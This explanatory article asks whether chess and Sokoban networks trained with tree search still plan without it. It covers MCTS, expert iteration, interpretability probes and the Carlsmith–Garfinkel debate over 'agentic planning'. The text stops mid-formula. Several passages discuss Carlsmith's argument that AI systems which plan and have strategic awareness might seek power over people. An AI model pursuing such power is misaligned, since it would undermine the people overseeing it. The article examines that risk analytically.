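# Explicit Tree Search and Planning Learned into Policy Networks

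## What is the difference between searching for a move and having learned one?

Computer programs choose moves in games such as chess in two main ways. In explicit search, a program generates possible continuations from the current position, evaluates where they lead and picks the move with the best result. The other way is to train a neural network, called a policy network, on a very large number of positions. The network takes in a position and returns a probability for each possible move, and the program plays the most probable one. Running a network once from input to output is called a forward pass. AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that reached superhuman strength in chess, shogi and Go, combines the two methods. It searches during training, and its network learns to predict the result of the search. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program, follows the same design.

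After training a chess network with search, an operator can switch the search off, and the network still plays well, choosing each move in a single pass. It is unclear whether the network is still planning. The planning may have happened during training and left only its results, much as someone who has driven a route many times no longer consults the map. Or the network may have learned, somewhere in its layers, a procedure that works through future moves. Researchers have begun to examine the insides of networks to find out, mainly using Leela and agents that play Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets.

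The answer also matters outside games. Joseph Carlsmith argues that advanced AI might seek power over people if it does agentic planning, that is, if it uses a model of the world to work out how to achieve its objectives and then acts on the plans it has made. If a network that has learned to do what a search does can meet that description, the lack of a visible search procedure is no reason to dismiss his argument.

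### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from the rewards that follow its actions. A state is the situation at a given moment. In chess, it consists of the arrangement of the pieces, the side to move and a few other facts, such as whether a king may still castle. An action is a choice open to the agent, which in chess is a legal move. A policy is a rule that assigns to every state an action, or a probability for each action. It can use any method to do this, including a lookup table, a neural network or a long computation such as a search.

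A reward is a number that the agent receives after acting. In chess it usually comes only at the end, for instance +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Since most moves bring no reward of their own, the agent needs an estimate of what they lead to, and a value function supplies it. The value of a state s under a policy is the total reward that the agent can expect if it starts from s and follows the policy:

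v(s) = the expected value of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. An action-value is the same quantity for a given state and first action. A value network is a neural network that estimates these values. A player with a perfect value function would not need deep search, because it could compare the positions one move ahead and choose the move that leads to the best one.

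A model of the environment is anything that predicts the next state and the reward from the current state and an action. (Engineers also call a neural network "a model", which is a different use of the word.) The rules of chess are an exact model of the board, but they do not predict the opponent's reply.

Model-based reinforcement learning plans using a model of the environment, which it often has to learn first. Model-free reinforcement learning has no such model and instead strengthens actions that have tended to be followed by rewards. *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning*, a 2026 review by Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues, describes the trade-off. A model-based system is slow and computationally demanding, but it can find good actions in states it has never encountered. A model-free system is fast but depends on past experience of the same or similar states.

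"Model-free" describes how engineers built and trained a system, but doesn't specify what the trained network computes. Researchers have usually reserved the word "planning" for agents with an explicit model. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) relax that requirement in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. They say an agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts under their influence, however it makes those predictions. A model-free agent could in principle do all of this.

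### Planning at the moment of decision and planning in training

An agent can plan when it has to choose an action, or beforehand. Alver and Precup (2022), in *Understanding Decision-Time vs. Background Planning in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe any planning procedure as a function that takes a model and a policy and returns a policy that is better according to the model. In decision-time planning, the agent runs this procedure after it reaches a state, to pick one action for that state. It typically unrolls the model, computes values for the available options, acts, and discards the values. In background planning, the agent uses simulated experience to improve a stored value function across many states, and when it acts it only looks up the stored values. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* distinguishes the two by whether the agent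 uses its model while it interacts with the environment or between interactions, and gives MuZero, a successor of AlphaZero that learns its own model, as an example of decision-time planning.

*Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that decision-time planning with an accurate model lets behaviour adapt quickly. This kind of planning suits games in which a player has seconds or minutes for each move, but planning beforehand is better when an answer has to come at once. An agent can also combine the two by planning for its current state and saving the result, which gives it a better starting point next time. In training, AlphaZero uses each search to choose the current move, and its network learns some of what the search found.

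Saving the results of planning in a network is a form of amortization, an accounting term for spreading a large cost over many later periods. In amortized planning, most of the computation happens during training, and each later decision takes little because the network approximates the planner's answer directly. For *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) took 10 million human games and had Stockfish 16, a leading chess engine that searches, spend 50 milliseconds on each legal move in every position. This yielded about 15.3 billion move evaluations and would have taken a single copy of Stockfish roughly 8,864 days, or some 24 years. They then trained networks to predict the evaluations.

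The chess players built by Ruoss and colleagues show how small the difference between recalling a move and looking ahead can be. One version takes the position and returns a move in a single pass through the network. Another runs the network once for each legal move and plays the move with the highest predicted value. A third uses the rules of chess to make each legal move on a copy of the board, evaluates the resulting positions, and picks the one that is worst for the opponent. Ruoss and colleagues describe all three as free of explicit search, but the third uses a model to look one move ahead, which by the usual definition is a very rudimentary form of decision-time planning.

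Networks also differ in how much computation they can put into a decision. A feedforward network passes its input once through a fixed sequence of layers, so any planning it does in that pass has to fit within its depth. The largest network of Ruoss and colleagues has 16 layers, and it uses all 16 whether the move is an easy recapture or a deep sacrifice. A recurrent network applies the same weights repeatedly and carries an internal state from one round to the next, so an operator can give it more rounds without adding weights. The Sokoban agent that Bush and colleagues studied runs three rounds for every action. A search program can also vary its computation, continuing for as long as the clock allows.

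### Two perfect players of noughts and crosses

Noughts and crosses is small enough to show why good moves are weak evidence of planning. Only 5,478 positions can arise in it, and the game is a draw if both sides play correctly. Take this position, with X to move and digits marking the empty squares:

```
 1 | 2 | X
---+---+---
 X | O | O
---+---+---
 7 | X | O
```

A program that searches to the end of the game tries each empty square in turn. If X takes 2 or 7, O takes 1 and completes the diagonal. If X takes 1, X blocks the diagonal and threatens to complete both the top row at 2 and the left column at 7, and O can stop only one. The program therefore scores square 1 as a win and the other two as losses, assuming O always makes its best reply. This is minimax search, which works back from the ends of games, taking the maximum score on the program's own turns and the minimum on the opponent's.

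We could run the program once on every unfinished position, write each chosen move into a table, and delete the program. A player that looks up the current position in the table would make the same move as the program in every position that can occur, so nobody could tell the two apart from a record of their games, however long. Since only the program works through the consequences of its moves, perfect play alone cannot show that a system plans.

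Nor does it show that anyone ever planned. A learner can fill a table of values by playing many games and adjusting its estimates as it goes. After a move from state s to a later state s′, it changes the value of the earlier state a little:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[V(s′) − V(s)]

where α is a small positive number that sets the speed of learning. This learner does look one move ahead, to compare the positions it could move to, but it has no model of the opponent and never searches through sequences of moves. Against a short-sighted opponent it will still learn to set traps that take several moves to spring. Good values further along the game have leaked back, one update at a time, to the positions that lead there.

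The program and the table behave differently when the game changes. Suppose that three in a row now loses. A programmer can alter one line of the search program and it will play the new game correctly, but many of the table's moves will be bad until someone recomputes it. Tests of this kind are more informative than a score, though they also have limits. Psychologists have encountered this difficulty when studying people. They use a task in which two successive choices lead to a reward, and in which model-based and model-free learners should behave differently. Kuperwajs and colleagues report that some researchers now think a more sophisticated model-free learner could produce the apparently model-based behaviour, while others argue that planning with a mistaken model of the task could produce apparently model-free behaviour.

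### Why a table will not do for chess

Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, considered both of these players for chess and found both impractical. With about 30 legal moves in a typical position and about 40 moves per side in a game, a search to the end would have to cover some 10¹²⁰ variations. At one variation per microsecond, choosing the first move would take more than 10⁹⁰ years. A "dictionary" with the correct move for every position would need roughly 10⁴³ entries by Shannon's estimate. Tromp's more recent estimate, in *John's Chess Playground*, is about 4.8 × 10⁴⁴ legal positions.

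The training set of Ruoss and colleagues contains about 530 million positions, or around one in 10³⁶ legal chess positions. That ratio somewhat overstates the case against memorisation, because most legal positions would never arise between sensible players. The overlap between the training data and new positions is a better measure. In a test set drawn from another month's games, 14.7% of positions also occurred in the training data, most of them from the opening moves. Among 10,000 chess puzzles, the share was 1.33%. A network that plays well in the remaining positions must generalise, because it never trained on them.

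Generalising well is hard in chess because the value of a position can depend on the next few moves, as Shannon also saw. Since no machine could search to the end of the game, he proposed searching a few moves deep and then applying an approximate evaluation, which counts a queen as 9, a rook as 5, a bishop or knight as 3 and a pawn as 1, with small corrections for features such as weak pawns. He warned that this works only in quiet positions. Halfway through an exchange of queens, White is a queen ahead for one move, so counting the pieces at that moment gives a badly wrong evaluation. Search corrects the error by playing out the exchange. A network without search has to give a sensible answer in the middle of the exchange, so its forward pass must do part of the work that search did. It might calculate, or it might use many learned patterns instead, and we can't tell which from the quality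 of its moves.

### Ratings, and tools for looking inside

Chess strength is normally given on the Elo scale, which turns results between players into numbers. If D is a player's rating minus the opponent's, the player's expected score per game, with a win worth 1 and a draw worth ½, is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

Equal ratings give an expected score of 0.5. A lead of 100 points gives about 0.64, a lead of 200 about 0.76 and a lead of 400 about 0.91. Only differences between ratings are meaningful, and only within the same pool of players, so a rating is of little use unless its pool is named. For example, the largest network of Ruoss and colleagues had a rating of 2895 in fast games against humans on the website Lichess, but 2299 against other programs there.

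To find out how a network arrives at its moves, researchers study its activations, the numbers its units compute during a forward pass. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some feature from these activations, such as the square a piece will move to two turns later. For each possible answer, a linear probe computes a sum of the activations multiplied by learned weights, and it predicts the answer with the largest sum. Researchers keep the probe simple because a powerful one might compute the feature itself rather than read it from the activations.

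Even a simple probe can succeed by reading information that the network didn't learn to represent. The usual control is to train the same kind of probe on a network with the same design but random weights. That network has learned nothing, but its activations still carry a scrambled copy of the board, and a probe may be able to read a good deal from it. Only the improvement over the random network is evidence of something learned in training. Bush and colleagues use a related baseline, in which a second set of probes gets the raw board instead of the activations. With either control, a successful probe shows that the information is present, but the network may not use it.

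Testing whether a network uses a piece of information requires an intervention. In activation patching, a researcher runs the network on two inputs, such as two chess positions that differ by one pawn and call for different moves. The researcher then copies the activations at one place from one run into the other and measures how far the output shifts. A large shift means that the choice of move depends on information carried there. Ablation is a cruder method in which the researcher removes a component, by setting its output to zero or to its average, and measures how much performance drops. This drop can overstate the component's importance, because removal can put the network into a condition that never arises in normal play. It can also understate it, because another part of the network can compensate for the missing component.

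## What must a system do to count as an agentic planner?

Joseph Carlsmith introduced the term "agentic planning" in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report he wrote at Open Philanthropy. His argument is about AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power in today's world, such as scientific research or military strategy. They plan agentically. They also have "strategic awareness", which means that the models they plan with represent the effects of gaining or keeping power over people fairly accurately. A system can have one of these properties without the others. Carlsmith counts the Go program AlphaGo as an agentic planner, but it has no strategic awareness because its model of the world covers only the Go board. A chess network could likewise be an agentic planner without posing a threat to anyone.

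### Carlsmith's definition

Carlsmith starts from human examples. Someone plans a trip from New York to San Francisco and then takes it, or works out the safest way to cut down a tree and then cuts it down. He describes this kind of thinking as having two parts:

- (a) The person uses a model of the world that represents how possible actions cause outcomes.
- (b) The person selects actions that lead to outcomes that rate highly by certain criteria, which are the person's objectives.

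A program that did exactly this would choose the action

a* = argmax U(M(s, a))

where s is the current situation, M(s, a) is the outcome that the model predicts if the program takes action a, U is the score of that outcome, and "argmax" means the action for which the score is highest. The program that plays noughts and crosses by searching to the end of the game fits this formula, if M includes the opponent's best replies.

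Carlsmith leaves open whether humans really do (a) and (b), which is disputed. For his purposes, human thinking only needs to be close enough to (a) and (b) that we can predict what people will do by assuming they do both. For example, if a friend wants to be in San Francisco by Friday and a strike closes the airport, we expect her to look up trains. Carlsmith applies the same standard to machines, which can use any algorithm and any form of representation, provided that these are "close enough, at some level of abstraction" to (a) and (b) to justify similar predictions.

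He also lists conditions that he is not imposing. An agentic planner, in his sense, does not need:

- an explicitly represented objective function, such as a formula that scores outcomes;
- behaviour that is usefully described as maximizing expected utility;
- to plan in all circumstances;
- to make it easy for observers to tell whether it is planning;
- objectives that are simple, long-term, constant, or reducible to a set of intrinsic values;
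- to be a single unit, since many interacting systems could together form a planner even if none of them plans agentically alone;
- the ability to modify itself or to learn online, that is, while it is in use;
- any particular range of actions, since a system that can only answer questions may qualify;
- plans about the outside world, since it could plan how to divide its own internal resources;
- ongoing, open-ended goals, since it could plan only when it has a task, and only for a single action.

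A trained chess network can still count as an agentic planner under Carlsmith's definition, even though it has fixed weights, returns one move at a time, contains no objective function that anyone wrote down, and gives no outward sign of how it chose its move.

Carlsmith counts AlphaGo, AlphaZero and MuZero as agentic planners, along with, as far as he understands them, various self-driving cars. He excludes thermostats, forest fires and balls rolling downhill, because they do nothing close to using a model of the world to pursue the outcomes they cause. Writing an excellent business plan on request doesn't make a language model an agentic planner either, because the model didn't use the plan to select its own actions. Carlsmith is unsure about AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft. It carries out complex, flexible strategies over long stretches of play, but he considers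 it an open question how far it represents the long-term consequences of its actions and acts in light of them. AlphaStar acts through a trained network with no explicit search, so it resembles a chess network playing without search more closely than any of his clear cases do.

### How close is "close enough"?

The lookup table for noughts and crosses poses a problem for this standard. In the ordinary game, anyone who assumes that the table looks ahead and wants to win will correctly predict all its moves. If successful prediction were enough, the table would count as an agentic planner, as would any other system that played perfectly, however it worked.

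Carlsmith probably doesn't intend a purely behavioural reading. He applies the words "close enough" to a system's algorithms and representations, and uses prediction to measure how close they are. His doubt about AlphaStar would also make little sense on that reading, because anyone can watch its games. He similarly says that GPT-3, an early large language model, might do something like agentic planning as it generates text, but that the outputs people have observed need not reveal this directly.

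A better reading requires the predictions to hold across a wider range of situations. The table then doesn't qualify, because someone who thinks it looks ahead will wrongly expect it to cope with a change of rules. On this reading, the internal mechanism matters because it determines what a system will do in situations nobody has tried. Carlsmith does not say how wide the range has to be, and there may be no precise answer. He describes similarity to human planning as a matter of degree along several dimensions, including how sophisticated and flexible the models and plans are.

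He is also wary of the contrast between planning and heuristics. When we pull a hand away from a hot stove, we follow a basic if-then rule in the nervous system, without a plan. But all complex thinking consists of many simpler steps, each of which could look like an if-then rule by itself. The code for minimax search is also a short list of such rules. So even if a chess network "only" applies heuristics, we can conclude very little about whether it plans until we know what the heuristics compute together.

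### Does AlphaGo plan without its tree search?

Carlsmith (2021), in *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, published most of the reviews that Open Philanthropy had requested from outside experts, with some of his replies. One reviewer, the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel, disagreed with him at length about planning. In his answers to Open Philanthropy's *Alignment report reviewer questions*, Garfinkel started from an account of planning based loosely on Richard Sutton's reinforcement learning textbook. A system can improve its policy by trying things in the real world, or by using a simulation that predicts how different policies would perform. Garfinkel defined planning as using a simulation to update a policy, and said people tend to use the word when the simulation is somehow internal to the system. He gave AlphaGo's tree search as an example of planning. He said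 that Dactyl, a robotic hand that practised with a Rubik's cube in a simulator, was learning, because the simulator seems external to it. He acknowledged that the boundary isn't firm.

Garfinkel then proposed that a planner must be able to get better at some tasks without learning from real experience. A person with several errands to run may set out on an inefficient route, but will probably find a better one after a few minutes' thought. A feedforward network with frozen weights can't do this, because it improves only when someone updates the weights. He could not see how such a network could plan, no matter how large it was or how long it was trained. He was more open to recurrent networks, which could improve their answer over extra steps. The most relevant evidence, in his view, would be that certain models perform dramatically better with more "time to think". *Path Channels and Plan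 Extension Kernels* (2025) has since described several analogues of classic search inside a recurrent network of this kind that plays Sokoban.

In his replies on Open Philanthropy's form, Carlsmith described a different process, one that centrally determines a decision in a particular case, whether or not it changes how the system would respond in general. In his view, a feedforward network with fixed weights could plan by simulating the results of various actions and deciding on that basis. He also distinguished planning as a way of producing a policy from planning as something a policy does. A system that learned only from real experience would still be a planner in the sense that concerned him if its resulting policy made plans as the need arose.

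Garfinkel took the argument further in the comments on Carlsmith's LessWrong post, where he compared AlphaGo with and without tree search. With tree search, the program simulates the implications of different plays and uses them to reach better decisions, but he could see no sense in which it does this without tree search. With good enough training, the network alone might match human players, but its underlying cognition would still differ from that of people who think ahead. Garfinkel added that if a thinner conception of planning covered both versions, he would no longer understand what the distinction between planners and other systems meant or why it mattered.

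Daniel Kokotajlo, another of the reviewers, replied that AlphaGo without search probably does not run very detailed simulations, but that nobody knew enough to rule it out. He predicted that if engineers kept making the network bigger and training it for longer, it would eventually do something like simulation, because the simplest circuit that scored highly in training would be one that did.

Garfinkel said he would probably disagree, for two reasons. First, a chess player can think about a position and reject the move that first looked obvious, and a search program can similarly improve its choice by running longer. Without search, AlphaGo takes whatever action is "already baked into its policy", and more time would not improve the decision. Second, planning tends to involve many steps in sequence, and eight layers, the figure he used, did not seem nearly enough. His position was softer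 than in his review, since he now allowed that a feedforward network with a huge number of layers could conceivably plan in a loose sense. He remained unsure whether adding layers would tend to make planning appear. Kokotajlo agreed about the eight layers, but asked why it was important that a planner be able to improve without learning.

Neither Garfinkel nor Kokotajlo offered evidence from inside the network. Garfinkel reasonably guessed that it simulates nothing, and Kokotajlo reasonably replied that it might. The number of layers limits how much a network can simulate, but we can't infer from it whether a given network simulates anything. To settle the question, researchers would have to examine the network, and the two sides would have to agree on what to look for.

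### Carlsmith's strict and loose senses

In the same comments, Carlsmith tried to state how his sense of planning differed from Garfinkel's. In his own loose sense, "Joe-planning", something like simulations takes place and helps determine the output "in the right way". In the strict sense he attributed to Garfinkel, "Ben-planning", something like simulations takes place and makes the agent's overall policy different and better.

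Carlsmith suggested a test to distinguish strict from loose planning. An agent receives an input, runs its simulations and responds, then receives the same input again. If the first round of simulation can improve the second response, the agent plans in the strict sense. Loose planning doesn't require this. He granted that people generally plan in both senses, since someone who thought about a problem yesterday is usually better placed to solve it today. He also granted that shallow feedforward networks would struggle to do much planning, even in the loose sense.

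The repeated-input test is flawed because a system can carry out an explicit tree search and still fail it. Suppose a deployed copy of AlphaZero has fixed weights, runs a fixed number of simulations for each move and discards the tree afterwards. If an operator gives it the same position twice, it starts both searches with the same network and an empty tree, so on average the second search is no better than the first, and the copy fails the test. AlphaZero's training loop passes because there the network learns from earlier searches.

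The repeated-input test therefore identifies systems that keep the results of their planning. A chess player with severe amnesia who carefully worked out every move and then forgot it would fail. Garfinkel counted AlphaGo's tree search as planning both in his review and in the comments, so the test can't capture what he meant.

The confusion comes from the word "policy". If AlphaGo's policy is the network's first guess, then the search does produce a better policy for the current position, even if the program discards it a second later. Alver and Precup use the word this way in their account of planning. But if the policy is the whole program's way of turning positions into moves, including the search, then the search doesn't update the policy, because it is part of how the policy works. Carlsmith read Garfinkel in the second way, though in his replies on the Open Philanthropy form he said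 he wasn't sure what Garfinkel counted as part of the policy.

Garfinkel's test, whether a system benefits from more time to think, gives more sensible results here. The deployed AlphaZero passes because an operator can raise the number of simulations and generally get a better move. A feedforward network fails because it has no such setting. But some planners also fail. A program that searches noughts and crosses to the end gains nothing from extra time, since it already plays perfectly. If its programmer permanently fixed the search depth at two moves, it would still fail, even though it would compare futures before choosing. Systems that don't plan can also pass. A Go program could run its network on all eight rotations and reflections of the board and average the results. This would use eight times the computation and probably improve its play a little, but the program wouldn't consider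 any future moves.

Carlsmith's loose sense also has a gap, in the phrase "in the right way". A program might simulate for so long that it runs short of time and has to play a stored move. The simulations would then affect the output, but their content would make no difference. To count as planning, a simulation has to influence the choice through what it predicts, so that an action becomes more likely when its predicted outcome is better. The word "simulations" may also be too narrow. Replying to Garfinkel's summary of the report, Carlsmith said that thinking of planning in terms of simulations was more specific than what he had in mind, and his report mentions algorithms that work backwards from a desired end state.

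Garfinkel worries that a thin conception of planning would blur the distinction, but the thin conception doesn't cover every competent network. The lookup table is not a planner in this sense, and AlphaGo's network may or may not be one. The thin conception is harder to apply, because finding learned planning requires experiments on the network, whereas anyone who can read a program's source code can see whether it contains an explicit search. Carlsmith accepts this difficulty because an agent that models the consequences of its actions could notice that power would help it, whether the modelling happens in an explicit search or inside the network.

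### Habits and goal-directed actions

Psychologists have a similar problem with animals. They call an action goal-directed if the animal performs it because it expects and wants a certain outcome, and habitual if a situation triggers the action because it was rewarded there in the past. A rat's lever press for food could be either kind, and both look the same.

Experimenters separate the two with a devaluation test. They first train the rat to press the lever for food pellets. Then, away from the lever, they make the pellets unattractive, for example by making the rat ill after it eats some. Finally, they return the rat to the lever, which now delivers nothing, so the rat cannot learn anything new about the pellets. If it immediately presses less than a rat whose pellets kept their appeal, it must have combined two facts it learned separately, that pressing brings pellets and that pellets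 are now bad. Rats usually press less after moderate training. After long training they often keep pressing, which suggests that the action has become a habit.

A small calculation shows why the timing matters. Suppose that each press brings a pellet with probability 0.2, that the rat values a pellet at 10, and that doing something else is worth 1. Pressing is then worth 0.2 × 10 = 2, so the rat presses. When the value of a pellet falls to 0, a rat that works out the value of pressing from a model gets 0.2 × 0 = 0 and stops at once. A rat with a habit has stored only the number 2. It has to learn from unrewarded presses, for instance by the rule

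Q ← Q + α(0 − Q)

where Q is the stored value of pressing and α is the speed of learning. If α is 0.1, each press multiplies the stored value by 0.9, and it takes seven presses to bring it below 1. A habitual rat whose pellets were still attractive would slow down at the same rate, because its lever also delivers nothing. That is why the experimenters compare the two groups.

This devaluation test is hard to apply to a chess network because the network has no input that could indicate that checkmate now loses, whereas a rat can discover that pellets make it ill. Explicit search only partly solves this problem. A programmer could change how AlphaZero scores finished games, but most of its searches stop well before the end of the game and rely on a value network trained under the old rules. AlphaZero would therefore adapt near the end of a game but play badly earlier until it was retrained.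 Since Carlsmith counts AlphaZero as a planner, failing the test can't be enough to rule a system out.

A system can also pass this test without planning. Some networks are trained on many goals and receive the current goal as part of their input. They can switch goals immediately because they have learned a suitable habit for each one. The test is more informative when the new goal is unlike any in the training data, so that no learned habit fits it.

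### Five tests for a trained network

The definition and the disputes about it suggest five tests to apply to experiments on trained networks:

1. **Are future actions or states represented?** Researchers should be able to read them from the network's activations better than from a control.
2. **Do these representations cause the choice?** If researchers change the representation of a future move, the present move should change in the way that a plan containing the new move would predict.
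3. **Does the network compare alternatives by their outcomes?** It could represent the moves it is about to make simply because it recognises a familiar pattern. Evidence of comparison would be that it represents more than one option and turns away from an option when researchers make its predicted outcome worse.
4. **Does more computation improve the decision?** The gain should come from considering more of the future, and not from averaging or from some other general benefit of extra processing.
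5. **Does behaviour adapt without retraining when the goals or rules change?** The change should be one that the training data did not cover.

Here is how four systems would do:

| System | Future represented | Future causes the choice | Alternatives compared | More computation helps | Adapts to changed rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table for noughts and crosses | No | No | No | No | No |
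| Search program for noughts and crosses | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, up to the end of the game | Yes |
| AlphaZero with tree search | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | In part |
| AlphaZero's network in one forward pass | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | No way to add any | Unknown |

The first three tests come closest to Carlsmith's definition. A network that passed all three would be choosing actions by their predicted outcomes, even if it had a fixed amount of computation and could play only one game. Garfinkel would also require the fourth before calling this planning in more than a loose sense. The fifth shows how far we can rely on the description "it plans" to predict what the network will do in an unfamiliar situation. A network that passed the first three but failed the fifth would be a planner with a narrow range, much as AlphaGo is a planner that can play only Go.

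## How is tree search trained into a policy network?

AlphaZero learns by playing against itself. A Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) chooses the moves in these games, and training then adjusts the network to predict which moves the search favoured and who won. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017) uses a single network as both the policy network and the value network. In chess, the network takes in the last eight board positions and some facts such as castling rights. It returns a probability for each legal move and a value v, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win.

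### How the search works

The search starts from the current position, which is the root of a tree, and adds further positions in a series of simulations. Each simulation has four steps:

1. Selection. The program walks down the tree from the root, choosing a move at each position by the rule given below, until it makes a move that leads out of the tree.
2. Expansion. It uses the rules of the game to work out the resulting position and adds it to the tree.
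3. Evaluation. It runs the network once on the new position. The policy output supplies a starting probability for each move there, and the value output estimates how the game will end. If the game is already over, the program uses the actual result.
4. Backing up. It carries the value back along the path to the root and updates the statistics of every move on the way. The sign flips at each level, because what is good for one player is equally bad for the other.

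The name "Monte Carlo" comes from older versions of the method, which evaluated a new position by playing random moves from it to the end of the game. AlphaZero uses the network's value estimate instead.

At each position s, the selection rule picks the move a with the highest score:

score(s, a) = Q(s, a) + c · P(s, a) · √(Σ N(s, b)) / (1 + N(s, a))

The symbols mean the following:

- Q(s, a) is the average value of the simulations that have played a from s, as seen by the player to move.
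- P(s, a) is the prior, the probability that the network gave to a when the program evaluated s.
- N(s, a) is the number of simulations that have played a from s, and Σ N(s, b) is the total over all moves b.
- c is a constant that sets how strongly the search explores.

The part after the plus sign is an exploration bonus. It is largest for moves that the network gives a high prior probability and the search has rarely tried. Each visit to a move shrinks its bonus, while visits to other moves slowly raise it, so the search eventually tries a neglected move again if its prior isn't zero.

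Q averages over everything the search has tried after a move, including the opponent's bad replies, while minimax would count only the best reply. Q moves closer to the minimax value as the search continues, because the same rule chooses the opponent's moves and sends most visits to the strong ones. Silver and colleagues suggest that averaging suits a neural network, whose evaluations contain occasional large errors. These tend to cancel out in a big subtree, whereas minimax carries the largest of them up to the root.

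### One selection, worked through

Suppose the player to move has three legal moves, A, B and C, nine simulations have passed through this position, and c = 1.5. The square root of the total visits is 3, so each move's bonus is 4.5 × P / (1 + N).

| Move | Prior P | Visits N | Average value Q | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 5 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| B | 0.3 | 3 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.74 |
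| C | 0.1 | 1 | 0.00 | 0.23 | 0.23 |

The search explores B next, although the network gave A twice the probability of being best. The good average result of the three simulations through B outweighs A's higher probability.

The search's next choice depends on the value of the position it reaches. Suppose the new simulation reaches a position after B that the network values at −0.40 for our player. The average for B drops to (3 × 0.40 − 0.40) / 4 = 0.20. With ten visits in total, the scores are now 0.57 for A, 0.48 for B and 0.24 for C, so the search goes back to A. If the network had valued the new position at +0.60, B would have scored 0.73 and the search would have explored B further.

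### The training step

In training, AlphaZero runs 800 simulations for every move, which takes about 40 milliseconds in chess. Suppose the search in our example ends with 160 visits to A, 560 to B and 80 to C. The visit shares are 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, and they become the training target, written π. The program also samples its move from these shares, so it picks B with probability 0.7. In a match, it instead plays the most visited move.

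The network's own probabilities p were 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Training measures their distance from the target by the cross-entropy, −Σ π(a) log p(a), using natural logarithms:

−(0.2 × log 0.6 + 0.7 × log 0.3 + 0.1 × log 0.1) ≈ 1.18

If the network had matched the visit shares exactly, the loss would have been about 0.80. This is the lowest possible loss, and it is above zero because the target is spread over several moves.

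The network computes a raw score for each move and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function. The gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to each raw score is p(a) − π(a), which is +0.4 for A, −0.4 for B and 0 for C. Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so it lowers the score of A and raises that of B. A step of size 1 applied directly to the scores would change the probabilities to 0.42, 0.47 and 0.11 and reduce the loss to 0.92. Actual training instead changes the network's weights, in much smaller steps. All positions share those weights, so a correction in one position also affects the network's choices in others.

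The full loss for one position is

l = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + k‖θ‖²

Here z is the final result of the game for the player to move (+1, 0 or −1), v is the network's predicted value, θ stands for all the weights, and k is a small constant. The last term discourages large weights. If the network predicted v = 0.2 and the player went on to win, the value term would be (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64. Adding the policy term gives a loss of about 1.82, before the penalty on the weights. The result of a single game is a noisy estimate of a position's value, but over millions of games v approaches the average result.

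### The loop

The updated network guides the next searches. Because B now has a higher prior, a search in a similar position will examine it sooner and can use the simulations it saves to explore the replies to B. Better values also help, since the search results depend on the network's evaluations at the edge of the tree. A stronger search then gives the network better moves to imitate and better games to learn from, and the small improvements from each round accumulate. DeepMind (2017) described the same cycle when it announced AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's Go-only predecessor.

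Repeating the loop also extends how far ahead the network can predict. Suppose a search looks six moves deep and the network learns to predict its conclusions. The next search, also six moves deep, applies that network to the positions at the edge of its tree, so its conclusions reflect events up to twelve moves away. Values can therefore move back from the end of the game several moves per round, rather than one move at a time as in the noughts-and-crosses table.

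AlphaZero started with random weights and no knowledge of chess except the rules. Its chess training took nine hours and 44 million games. Silver and colleagues used 5,000 of Google's specialised processors to generate the games and only 64 to train the network, so far more computation went into search than into training. AlphaZero always used the latest network to generate games, whereas AlphaGo Zero used a new network only after it won 55% of its games against the previous best.

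If the network gives a strong move almost no probability, the search may never try it, and the training target will then repeat the network's mistake. To counter this, AlphaZero adds random noise to the priors at the root during training, so that simulations occasionally try moves with low priors.

### Expert iteration

Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, developed the same loop independently of DeepMind and called it expert iteration. They call the search the expert and the network the apprentice. The search finds a strong move for one position at a time, which takes a lot of computation. The network learns to imitate these moves, generalises to positions the search has never examined, and then guides the next searches. Ordinary imitation learning stops once the apprentice matches the expert, whereas expert iteration also improves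 the expert.

The loop works because the search supplies good moves and the network generalises from them to other positions. Search alone does not generalise in this way, as *Policy Gradient Search* (2019) points out. Progress in each round is limited by how much better the search expert is than the apprentice network, and by how closely the apprentice can match it.

Anthony and colleagues tested the method on Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing stones and each tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. They first ran MCTS without a network, using 10,000 simulations per move. They then trained two networks on 100,000 of its decisions, one to predict only the move it chose and the other to predict the share of visits it gave each move. The two networks predicted the chosen move about equally well, with error rates of 47.0% and 47.7%, but the one trained on visit shares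 was about 50 Elo points stronger. When two moves are almost equally good, the search divides its visits between them, so the loss penalizes the network only slightly for preferring either one. Training can therefore focus on positions where the choice matters more.

After three more batches of data, the apprentice won 87 of 162 games against the search it had learned from. Anthony and colleagues then used the apprentice's probabilities to guide the search, and the new expert won 97% of its games against the old one. Doubling the old expert's simulations would have given it a win rate of only 56%. Later in training, apprentices playing without search comfortably beat experts from earlier rounds.

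### Why visit counts make a sensible target

The selection rule began as a handmade heuristic. It isn't obvious why visit counts, which are a record of where a search spent its time, should tell a network how to play. Grill and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, proved that they approximate the solution to a well-defined problem. Among all possible sets of probabilities y for the moves, the solution is the one that maximises

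Σ Q(a) y(a) − λ · KL(P, y)

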